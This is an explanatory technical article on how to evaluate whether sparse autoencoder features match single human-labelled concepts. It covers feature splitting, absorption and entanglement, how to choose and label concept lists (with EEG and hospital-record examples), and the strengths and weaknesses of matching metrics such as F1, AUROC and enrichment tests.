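# Measuring whether learned features match single human concepts, and whether correlated concepts are entangled in them

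## What is measured, and what can go wrong in a learned dictionary

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms that a person can check. When a network processes an input (a sentence, a photograph, a minute of brain recording), each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites this vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one dictionary entry together with its activation on each input; some papers call it a "latent" or "neuron" instead. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept, meaning a property that people can name and label, such as "striped belly" or "abnormal recording". SAE training uses no labels, so it does not force features to match concepts. To check whether they do, an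 evaluator compares them with a concept taxonomy, which is a list of concepts, sometimes with a grouping or hierarchy, made independently of the dictionary.

### Why single neurons respond to several concepts

A single number in the vector, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so we can't simply skip the dictionary and read the neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

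The usual explanation is superposition. A layer can represent a property of the input as a direction in activation space, so that the activation vector is the sum of the directions for the properties present, each scaled by its strength. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property slightly shifts the readings for others, which is called interference. If the properties are rare, they seldom occur together, so interference stays low.

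In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, where all the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon, so neither of the two neurons could represent only one property. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a pigeonhole argument to make the general point that when there are more properties than neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. It is less clear how far the toy geometry carries over to large networks, as Elhage and colleagues warn.

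A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two properties, even though no feature directions overlap.

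### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE looks for the directions instead of the neurons. In the TopK version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted to large language models, an activation vector $a \in \mathbb{R}^d$ goes through two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

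The encoder subtracts a learned baseline $b$ from the input $a$ and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, which gives one score for each of the $n$ features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the $k$ chosen directions by their scores, sums them, and adds $b$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{a}$. Training adjusts the matrices and the baseline to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2$. Instead of TopK, older SAEs use a function that sets only negative scores to zero, and they add a penalty on the sum of the feature activations (the L1 penalty) to keep most of them at zero.

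The result depends on two settings, the dictionary size $n$ and the sparsity level $k$. The dictionary size is the number of directions available, and researchers often quote it as an expansion ratio, $n/d$. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries that ranged from 512 features (ratio 1) to 131,072 (ratio 256). The sparsity level limits how many features can be used to describe any one vector. Raising either setting makes reconstruction easier. Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead features, which never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead with them in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features.

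Low reconstruction error does not show that the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, which can reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own entry but has no structure.

### One feature for one concept, and one concept in one feature

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of concepts fixed in advance and defines a neuron as monosemantic if only inputs that share one particular concept activate it. This definition assumes that the concepts do not overlap, so that each input has exactly one. In real taxonomies, concepts usually overlap. For example, a brain recording can be classified both by the patient's age and as normal or abnormal.

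The definition requires only that the concept be present when the feature fires. A feature that fires on just three of a thousand striped birds, and on nothing else, would meet it. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) requires the feature's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, so the feature should also fire whenever the concept is present. Precision measures the first requirement (of the inputs on which the feature fires, the share that have the concept), and recall measures the second (of the inputs that have the concept, the share on which the feature fires). The F1 score is their harmonic mean.

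*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested several hundred SAEs on whether a feature tracks the first letter of a word. SAEs with few active features per input tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have the reverse.

Whether a feature counts as matching a single concept depends on the list of concepts it is compared with. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reports a feature for "Einstein" that breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This feature counts as one concept if the list has an entry for Einstein, and as three if it doesn't. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids the list by scoring a feature on how similar the images that activate it are to one another. That score agreed with human judges in 79% of comparisons,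 but it does not identify the concept, and a feature for two things that usually appear in the same picture could score well.

### Splitting, absorption and merging

Suppose someone labels 100 photographs for four concepts: bird, penguin, dog and leash. Forty show a bird, of which 20 are in flight, 12 are standing and 8 are penguins (also standing). Twenty-five show a dog and 15 a leash, with 10 showing both, and none of these contains a bird. A dictionary of four features could give each concept its own entry. An SAE might instead learn this one:

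| Feature | Fires on | Best concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birds in flight (20) | Bird | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Standing birds, except penguins (12) | Bird | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Penguins (8) | Penguin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Anything with a dog or a leash (30) | Dog | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Features 1 and 2 show *feature splitting*, in which one concept is spread over several features. Each fires only on birds, but neither fires on most of them. An evaluator who allows several features per concept can combine the two and raise recall to 0.80, so this kind of splitting need not do much harm. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a real case in which one feature tracked words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another tracked words beginning with a capital "L". They note that a single feature for both or a separate feature for each may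 be useful.

The missing 20% are the penguins, and the fault here is *feature absorption*. Feature 2 looks like a feature for standing birds, but it doesn't fire on penguins because feature 3 replaces it there. The decoder direction of feature 3 contains both "bird" and "penguin", so feature 3 alone can reconstruct what would otherwise need two active features. This reduces the L1 penalty in dictionaries trained with one, and in a TopK dictionary it frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

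In a dictionary for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a feature that seemed to track words starting with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", but a feature specific to that word did. Setting the "short" feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's first-letter answer, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature. They found absorption like this in every language-model SAE they tested. In a toy dictionary, four independent properties were each learned as a separate feature, but absorption appeared as soon as one property occurred only when another was present, just as every penguin is a bird.

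Feature 4 shows *merging*, which some papers call composition. Merging is hard to detect from a single score. An F1 of 0.91 for "dog" looks like a success, and only the comparison with "leash" (precision 0.50, recall 1.00) reveals the problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) attributes merging to sparsity, since one composite feature is sparser than two that keep firing together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute it to the reconstruction error when the dictionary is too narrow. They trained an SAE with a single feature on data with two underlying properties. When the properties were independent, the feature learned one of them cleanly. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the feature also included a component of the second, about a quarter as large as its main component. When the two tended not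 to occur together, the component of the second was negative. When the SAE had room for both properties, it learned them correctly if they were merely correlated. Both mechanisms seem plausible, and they can operate in the same dictionary.

Changing the dictionary size cannot fix both absorption and hedging, because absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, which ranged from 128 to 65,536 features, hedging never fell to zero.

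### Three meanings of entanglement

Papers use "entanglement" for at least three things, one of which is merging. Suppose each electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) in a collection has two labels: the patient's age group and whether the recording is abnormal.

*Label correlation* is a property of the data, so a cross-tabulation of the labels shows it without any model. For example, age and abnormality are correlated if 200 of 500 older patients have an abnormal recording but 100 of 500 younger patients do.

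*Feature entanglement* is a property of the dictionary in which one feature carries information about both concepts beyond what label correlation explains. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of abnormal recordings and 10% of normal ones, regardless of the patient's age. If 40% of older patients' recordings and 20% of younger patients' recordings are abnormal, the feature will fire on 38% of the older group and 24% of the younger. It appears to respond to age, but the difference comes only from label correlation. Comparing recordings that share one label removes this effect. The feature would be entangled if, among normal recordings alone, it fired on 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and it still responded to abnormality within each age group.

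An *off-target effect* is a change in one concept caused by an intervention aimed at another. For example, to test whether an intervention on age also affects abnormality, the evaluator alters the features that match age, decodes them back into activations, and applies a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict abnormality from activations. If the probe performs much worse than before, and worse than after altering the same number of random features, the intervention on age has also damaged the information about abnormality.

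A feature can match a single concept even when switching it off removes another concept too. In the photograph example, feature 3 has perfect precision and recall for "penguin", yet switching it off also deletes "bird" from the reconstruction. Such cases are easy to miss because "entangled" has two senses. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026), which grounds features in clinical labels, applies the word both to features that respond to several concepts and to concepts that an intervention cannot suppress separately.

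### Earlier scoring against labelled concepts

Researchers scored parts of networks against labels before the SAE work. *Network Dissection* (2017) tested each convolutional unit of an image classifier as a detector for every concept in Broden, a collection of images with labels for colours, textures, objects, scenes and similar concepts. As *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) summarises the procedure, the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations mark out regions of the images, and the unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap between these regions and the concept's labelled regions exceeds 4% of their union. A unit could pass for several concepts, but the analysis kept only the top-ranked one, so it could not show whether the unit detected that concept alone. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023)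 adds that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, and that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for that concept. In 2018 Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which start from a concept rather than a unit. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations with the concept from those without it, and used the classifier's direction to represent the concept. This method gives a direction whether or not any single unit lines up with it.

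The SAE papers of 2023 relied less on labelled data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) relied on automated interpretation of the features. In 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues judged that most earlier work had mainly studied the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, though some had measured precision. Such inputs are a poor guide to the faults above, because the top examples for a "starts with S" feature would not reveal that it misses the word "short". Gao and colleagues used labels again, testing every feature as a predictor on 61 labelled datasets and keeping the best for each, but they conceded that the test assumes a lot about which features are natural.

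### The order of an evaluation

An evaluation against a taxonomy runs roughly as follows.

1. Fix the concept list, label the inputs, and tabulate which labels occur together.
2. Run the dictionary on those inputs and set aside the dead features.
3. Match features to concepts, by hand or automatically, and allow several features per concept where splitting is likely.
4. Score exclusivity. A separable feature aligns with exactly one concept group, an entangled one with two or more, and an unaligned one with none although it fires.
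5. For features that align with several concepts, hold one label fixed at a time and see whether label correlation accounts for the overlap.
6. Intervene, on the input or on the features, and record what else changes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, put this after matching because a feature can track a label through background cues without encoding the concept.
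7. Repeat the scoring on baselines, including an SAE with random weights. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for every concept, and some will match well by luck.

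## Choosing the concept list and preparing the labelled data

Before scoring features, an evaluator has to decide what each label applies to, where the labels come from, and which labels count as the same concept. Each decision can change a feature's score even if the feature doesn't change.

### What each label applies to

Neural networks usually split an input into tokens, such as pieces of words, patches of an image or short stretches of a signal, and compute an activation vector for each. Features are therefore active on individual tokens, while labels often apply to something much larger. *CADENCE* (2026) applies an SAE to a model of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One recording has 1,200 tokens, each covering a tenth of a second on one of 12 leads, and the patient's age is the same for all of them.

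The mismatch matters most for brief events. The EEG recordings that Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used lasted about 34 minutes (roughly 2,000 seconds) on average, and about three quarters of the abnormal ones contained epileptiform discharges, which are short bursts of activity typical of epilepsy. Suppose a recording contains discharges in 40 of its 2,000 seconds, and a feature detects them perfectly. If every one-second token gets the recording's label, "abnormal", the feature's recall on this recording is only 0.02. The evaluator could instead score whole recordings, counting the feature as firing if it fires on any token. Recall is then perfect, but a feature that misfires on one token in a thousand would fire somewhere in 86% of normal recordings.

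Averaging over tokens avoids both extremes, although it dilutes brief events. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) averaged a language model's activations over all the tokens of a hospital discharge note before applying the SAE. They preferred this to using the last token's activation, which encodes a prediction of the next word rather than a summary of the note. Because the SAE receives only one averaged vector per note, a TopK dictionary can activate only $k$ features for the whole note. Where labels exist for single moments, such as the sleep spindles and eye movements labelled in *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), the evaluator can score each moment instead of averaging.

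### Where the labels come from

The notes came from MIMIC-IV, a collection of US hospital records in which trained coders label each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). These codes provide expert labels without new annotation, but they were not made for interpretability research. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that they often include entries copied from earlier stays or added for billing. They therefore used only each note's primary code, and grouped the codes into the 17 disease chapters of ICD-9, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. Taking at most 1,000 notes per chapter gave them 8,617 in total. In Qwen language models, the best single feature for a chapter reached an AUROC of 0.80–0.92 on held-out notes.

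Using one code per note removes some false labels but creates others. If a patient came in with heart failure and also had pneumonia, the note counts as a negative example for respiratory disease, so a feature's correct response to the pneumonia is counted as a false positive. Because each note has only one label, the labels also don't show when diseases occur together.

A label is useful only if the input contains evidence for it, because otherwise a poor score can't be used to judge the features. *ShifaMind* (2026), which predicts ICD codes from the same kind of notes, dropped two codes for the place where an injury happened and one for contact with COVID-19, because the notes rarely mention them and their F1 scores were near zero in early experiments.

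### Which labels count as one concept

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are labelled "dementia", and 70 of these are also labelled "Alzheimer's disease". A feature fires on 90 patients, of whom 80 have dementia, including 62 with Alzheimer's. The evaluator counts an F1 of at least 0.70 as a match.

| Concept group | Patients in group | Of these, feature fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
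| Dementia | 100 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 70 | 62 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Either label | 100 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

If the two labels are separate groups, the feature matches both and counts as entangled. If they form one group, it counts as separable.

The second verdict is more sensible here, because everyone with the narrower label also has the broader one. But merging can go too far. If the group were "neurological disease", a feature that fires on both dementia and epilepsy would also count as separable. Following an official classification doesn't guarantee sensible groups either. Grouping by ICD-9 chapter would separate senile dementia, which is listed under mental disorders, from Alzheimer's disease, which is listed under diseases of the nervous system. The evaluator should fix the groups before looking at any scores, and ideally repeat the scoring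 with a second grouping to see how many verdicts change.

### Nested concepts

Dogs and their breeds raise the same problem with more levels. A set of 1,000 photographs might include 100 of dogs, ten from each of ten breeds. A feature that fires equally on every dog and on nothing else has an F1 of 1.00 for "dog" and 0.18 for each breed, so by F1 it matches only "dog". But its AUROC is 0.95 for every breed, because 900 of the 990 photographs that don't show a given breed show no dog at all, and the feature ranks all 900 below the photographs of that breed. An evaluator who counts any AUROC above 0.90 as a match would conclude that the feature mixes eleven concepts, "dog" and the ten breeds.

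Evaluators should count a match to concepts on the same branch, such as "dog" and "poodle", as a match to one concept, and call a feature entangled only if it matches concepts on different branches, such as "dog" and "leash". To test whether a feature matches a breed, the evaluator can use only other dogs as negative examples, so that a general dog feature has an AUROC of 0.50. To test for the parent concept, the evaluator should compute recall separately for each breed, because overall recall could hide absorption. If poodles are 10% of the dog examples, a feature that detects every dog except the poodles still has an overall recall of 0.90.

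Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined whether SAEs learn parent and child features that behave consistently. They trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on activations from the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2 and from the multimodal model Gemma-4. For CLIP and DINOv2, they split a collection of captioned web images, using 500,000 to build the hierarchies, another 500,000 to score them, and the rest to train the SAEs. They built the hierarchies without a list of concepts, making feature $p$ a parent of feature $c$ if $p$ fired at least 90% of the time when $c$ did, with more weight given to inputs on which $c$ fired strongly.

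They then scored the links in several ways:

- *Implication* is the probability that the parent fires given that the child fires, $P(A_p = 1 \mid A_c = 1)$.
- *Dominance* is the share of inputs on which the parent fires at least as strongly as the child, when both fire.
- *Refinement* is the probability that at least one child fires when the parent does.
- *Conditional correlation* measures whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child, on inputs where at least one child fires.

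On CLIP, the ordinary TopK SAE produced a hierarchy of about 2,120 features, nearly all on two levels. The parents were usually more general than their children, but dominance, refinement and conditional correlation were all low. In every SAE type that had a hierarchy to score, many parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, where the parent doesn't fire at all. Only one type, an SAE that learns to reconstruct each activation with several different numbers of active features, had many features (about 1,150) at the third level or below. Another type has a two-level hierarchy built into its architecture, but its child features often had no clear meaning.

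The 90% rule excludes most cases of hard absorption, so these results don't show how common it is. But the measure of generality seems sound. When the researchers applied it to the human-made hierarchy of ImageNet classes, they found that the child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

Some learned groupings differ from those in a standard taxonomy. One parent feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to CLIP's training on captions, where these things share the word "pool". The feature would count as entangled if the concept list consisted of objects, although it matches a single word.

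A similar mismatch appears in medicine. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies SAEs to a model trained on MIMIC-IV records and reports that the features form a clinical ontology distinct from the ICD. The features are organised by the frequency of what they represent, and some single features appear to match known syndromes, which are sets of signs that tend to occur together. As with the "Einstein" feature, whether these features count as entangled depends on the concept list. A feature for a syndrome whose signs fall under several ICD chapters would count as entangled unless the list includes the syndrome. The claim of a distinct ontology relies on a language model's descriptions of the features. Such descriptions contain errors, which is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues used coded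 labels instead. The feature activations also aligned with held-out ICD phenotypes, so the two ontologies must overlap to some extent.

### Continuous concepts

Age has no natural categories, so evaluators often divide it into bins. Suppose patients' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80, and a feature fires on everyone between 50 and 65. With a bin for ages 50–65, the feature has an F1 of 1.00. With bins of 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80, its best F1 is 0.57, and it would probably count as unaligned. With looser thresholds, it might match two bins and count as entangled. Putting all the age bins into one concept group keeps the feature from counting as entangled, but it could still count as unaligned.

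The alternative is to predict the value itself. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) uses a list of 63 quantities that EEG researchers compute from the signal, such as the power in a frequency band. It fits a linear model to predict each quantity from the activations and measures $R^2$, the share of the variation that the model explains. Across three EEG models and five tasks, 89.6% of the 945 combinations of quantity, model and task passed the paper's threshold. This shows that the activation vector contains the information, but not that any single feature does. A linear fit to a single feature can also miss a strong relationship that isn't linear. The feature for ages 50–65 rises and then falls with age, so its linear correlation with age is weak even though it depends only on age. Plotting the feature's average activation at each age would reveal the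 pattern.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs spread a continuous concept over many features. They studied concepts such as age, temperature, years and days of the week in the language model Llama3.1-8B. The activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold, on which similar values are close together. An SAE could represent the manifold with a small, fixed group of features that are all active for every value, and encode the position in how strongly each one activates. Or it could "tile" the manifold, with different features covering different parts.

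To see which happens, they trained SAEs of five types and, for each concept, added features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the group had many more features than the manifold has dimensions. Most features covered limited, overlapping regions, a mixed state that the researchers call dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs had some features that tracked the decade and others that tracked the last digit, each of which fired on every tenth year. If the concept list divides years into decades, a feature for years ending in 4 will match none of the bins, even though it responds only to the year.

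An evaluator therefore needs to find the features that represent a continuous concept together. Bhalla and colleagues modelled which features fire together as

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is $+1$ if feature $i$ fires and $-1$ if it doesn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after accounting for the others. A strongly negative $J_{ij}$ is informative too, because two features that cover different parts of the same manifold rarely fire together. On three concepts with three features each, these links and simple conditional firing probabilities gave the clearest groups, while the similarity of the decoder directions failed to recover them. This was a small test on one layer of one model. The method removes indirect correlations, but two separate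 concepts that often occur together in the data could still produce a positive link.

### The co-occurrence table

Once the groups are fixed, the evaluator can count how often each pair of labels occurs together. The table below extends the EEG example of 500 older and 500 younger patients. The diagonal gives the number of patients with each label, and the other cells give the number with both labels. The figures in brackets are the numbers expected if the labels were independent, $n_i n_j / N$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the totals for the two labels and $N$ is the number of patients.

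| | Older | Abnormal | Dementia | Anti-seizure medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 | 200 (150) | 95 (50) | 60 (60) |
| Abnormal | | 300 | 60 (30) | 90 (36) |
| Dementia | | | 100 | 12 (12) |
| Anti-seizure medication | | | | 120 |

Medication is independent of age here but strongly correlated with abnormality. Dementia and age are the hardest pair to separate, because only 5 of the 100 patients with dementia are younger. Telling a dementia feature from an age feature depends on those 5 and on the 405 older patients without dementia, and no later correction can supply the missing cases. The table should count patients rather than time windows, because at 34 minutes per recording, 5 patients give about 170 one-minute windows, which makes the sample look much larger than it is.

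In long concept lists, most pairs of concepts occur together too rarely to examine. *ShifaMind* keeps only concepts that appear in at least 1% of a sample of 10,000 notes, which leaves 160 concepts, or 12,720 pairs. Two independent concepts that each appear in 1% of notes will occur together in about one note in 10,000.

### Why rare concepts give unstable scores

Scoring single concepts also requires a minimum frequency. If a feature fires on 80% of patients with some disease, its measured recall in a sample of 100 such patients will usually be between 0.72 and 0.88. In a sample of 10 it can easily be 0.6 or 1.0. Searching a large dictionary for the best match makes the problem worse. Suppose a concept has 3 positive examples among 1,000 inputs, and each of 16,000 features fires on a random 10% of the inputs. About 16 of these features will fire on all 3 examples by chance, each with an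 AUROC of about 0.95.

Collecting extra examples of rare concepts helps, but it changes precision and therefore F1. A feature that fires on 80% of positive examples and 1% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.85 if the concept is present in 10% of the data, and 0.57 if it is present in 1%. *CADENCE* over-samples rare heart conditions and notes that its frequencies are not population rates. An F1 score from such a sample would not carry over to ordinary patients. AUROC does not depend on how frequent the concept is.

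### Splitting the data by patient

Choosing the best feature for a concept and scoring it on the same data inflates the score, so evaluators choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another. All the data from one patient must go into the same part. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues split their data by patient into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 80:10:10, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used half of their patients for selection and half for evaluation.

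Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, show how much results can depend on whether the same people appear in the training and test data. They examined a chronic stress dataset with 70 recordings from 17 people. For 14 of these people, every recording had the same label, so recognising the person was enough to know the label. An earlier evaluation by another team had the same people in both the training and test data, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 across four splits. When Lin and colleagues kept people separate, three EEG models and five classical methods scored 0.43–0.50, which is no better than guessing. A feature that recognises one stressed person would likewise look like a stress feature if that person's recordings were in both the training and test data.

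Splitting by patient does not remove the problem entirely, because in a small group of patients some stable personal trait may happen to correlate with the label in both parts of the split. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset that Lin and colleagues tested, differences between people accounted for at least 13 times as much of the variance as in random data. Labels that change within a person, such as rested and sleep-deprived, let the evaluator compare each person with themselves. When Lin and colleagues removed the directions that identify people, accuracy for such labels rose by 6 to 12 percentage points in their main tests. Age group and most chronic diagnoses don't change between recordings, so this comparison is rarely possible for them.

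### Concepts missing from the list

A score can match a feature only to concepts on the list. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* groups its labels into sleep stages, brief events, demographics and diseases, and reports the share of unaligned features separately. An unaligned feature may be noise or may track something real that nobody labelled.

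The study of 63 EEG quantities gives a rough idea of how much a good list can leave out. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the quantities that the EEG models appeared to use. On average, it recovered 79% of the full models' advantage over random inputs, but the figure was about 99% for detecting depression and only 56% for detecting stress. The rest may come from unlisted concepts, or from combinations of listed ones that a linear classifier can't use.

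A concept missing from the list can also make an entangled feature look separable. Suppose a feature fires on 90 patients with dementia and on 10 others whose recordings contain an eye-movement artefact. If the list has no entry for the artefact, the evaluator will record it as a dementia feature with a precision of 0.90 and treat the other 10 patients as noise.

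## Matching features to concepts

For each pair of feature and concept, the evaluator has one list of how strongly the feature fires on each input and another of whether each input has the concept. A matching criterion reduces the two lists to one score. The common criteria penalise different mistakes, so the feature that best matches a concept under one criterion may not be the best match under another.

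### What each criterion rewards

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs have a concept, and three features are each either on or off.

| Feature | Fires on inputs with the concept (of 100) | Fires on inputs without it (of 9,900) | Correlation | AUROC | F1 | Enrichment z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 54.6 |
| Broad | 100 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 39.8 |
| Weak | 10 | 495 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 2.3 |

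Correlation and F1 are higher for the narrow feature, while AUROC is much higher for the broad one. The weak feature doesn't usefully match any concept, but its z of 2.3 would pass an uncorrected significance test.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation follows the label. It takes account of how strongly the feature fires, so it is sensitive to a few extreme values. For example, suppose a feature fires on exactly the 100 inputs out of 1,000 that have the concept, with strength 1 on 95 of them and strength 20 on the other five. Its F1 is 1.00, but its correlation with the label is only 0.41.

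AUROC uses only the ranking of the activations. For an on-off feature, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(1 + \text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate})$. The broad feature's 5% false-positive rate barely lowers its AUROC, although five out of six of its firings are wrong. The narrow feature is never wrong when it fires, but the 70 positive inputs it misses tie with all the negatives at zero, which lowers its AUROC. Such ties are common because most SAE features are zero on most inputs, so a feature that covers only part of a split concept gets a low AUROC.

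Computing F1 requires a threshold above which a feature counts as active. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero, which ignores how strongly the feature fires. F1 also has a baseline that depends on how common the concept is. A feature that fires on every input has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs with the concept. In the EEG collection that Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used, 57.8% of the patients are male, so a feature that always fires would score 0.73 for "male" if each patient counted once. For a concept present in 1% of the data, it would score 0.02. A fixed F1 cut-off such as 0.5 is therefore more demanding the rarer the concept is, and it is close to meaningless for common concepts.

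Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, put 18 metrics through two sanity checks. One check deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow for the feature. The other adds extra labels, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should score the original labels higher than either altered version. Only five metrics passed both checks:

- Pearson correlation
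- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs with both the firing and the concept, divided by the number with either
- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

AUROC was not among them. If a concept is rare, deleting half of its labels hardly lowers the AUROC, because the false positives are a small fraction of the many negatives. The general dog feature had an AUROC of 0.95 for every breed for the same reason.

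Precision or recall alone is no better. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a "pets" neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Its precision is perfect for "pet" and also for "animal", which is too general. Its recall is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU, of the three, singles out "pet". (Their paper swaps the names, because it treats the concept as a prediction of the neuron's firing. What they call recall is precision for Klotz and colleagues.)

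Judging a feature by its strongest activations, like judging it by precision, doesn't measure how many examples of a concept the feature misses. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on models of CT and MRI images and scored each feature on the ten images that activated it most. The score is high if these ten images show similar sets of organs and a small number of organs dominate. This is a quick way to compare SAE settings, which is what they used it for. Their 909,873 images are slices of 1,844 scans, roughly 490 per scan, so a feature's top ten could in principle all come from one patient.

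### Enrichment tests and what significance leaves out

An enrichment test checks whether a feature fires more often on inputs with the concept than chance would explain. If it fires on a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ inputs with the concept and a share $p_0$ of $n_0$ inputs without it, the usual statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all inputs on which it fires. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues use a one-sided z-test to find the features that are enriched for abnormality, age group, sex and two kinds of medication. Because it is one-sided, the test ignores features that fire *less* on the concept. A feature for healthy rhythms says a good deal about whether a recording is abnormal, but it would show up only if the evaluator also tested for "normal".

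A dictionary has thousands of features, so some will pass a significance test by chance. REVE, one of the three EEG models, has activation vectors of 512 numbers, so an expansion ratio of 8 gives a dictionary of 4,096 features. If none were related to a concept, about 205 would still have a p-value below 0.05. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ for which $p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$, and accepts every feature up to that rank. If the p-values are valid and the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features is at most $q$, which they set to 0.05.

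This correction limits chance matches, but the matches that survive it can still be weak. Suppose a feature fires on 5.5% of 50,000 EEG windows from older patients and 5.0% of 50,000 windows from younger ones. Then $z$ is about 3.5 and the p-value about 0.0002. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, this match survives the correction if about 16 other features have p-values at least as small. But the feature predicts age group barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5025.

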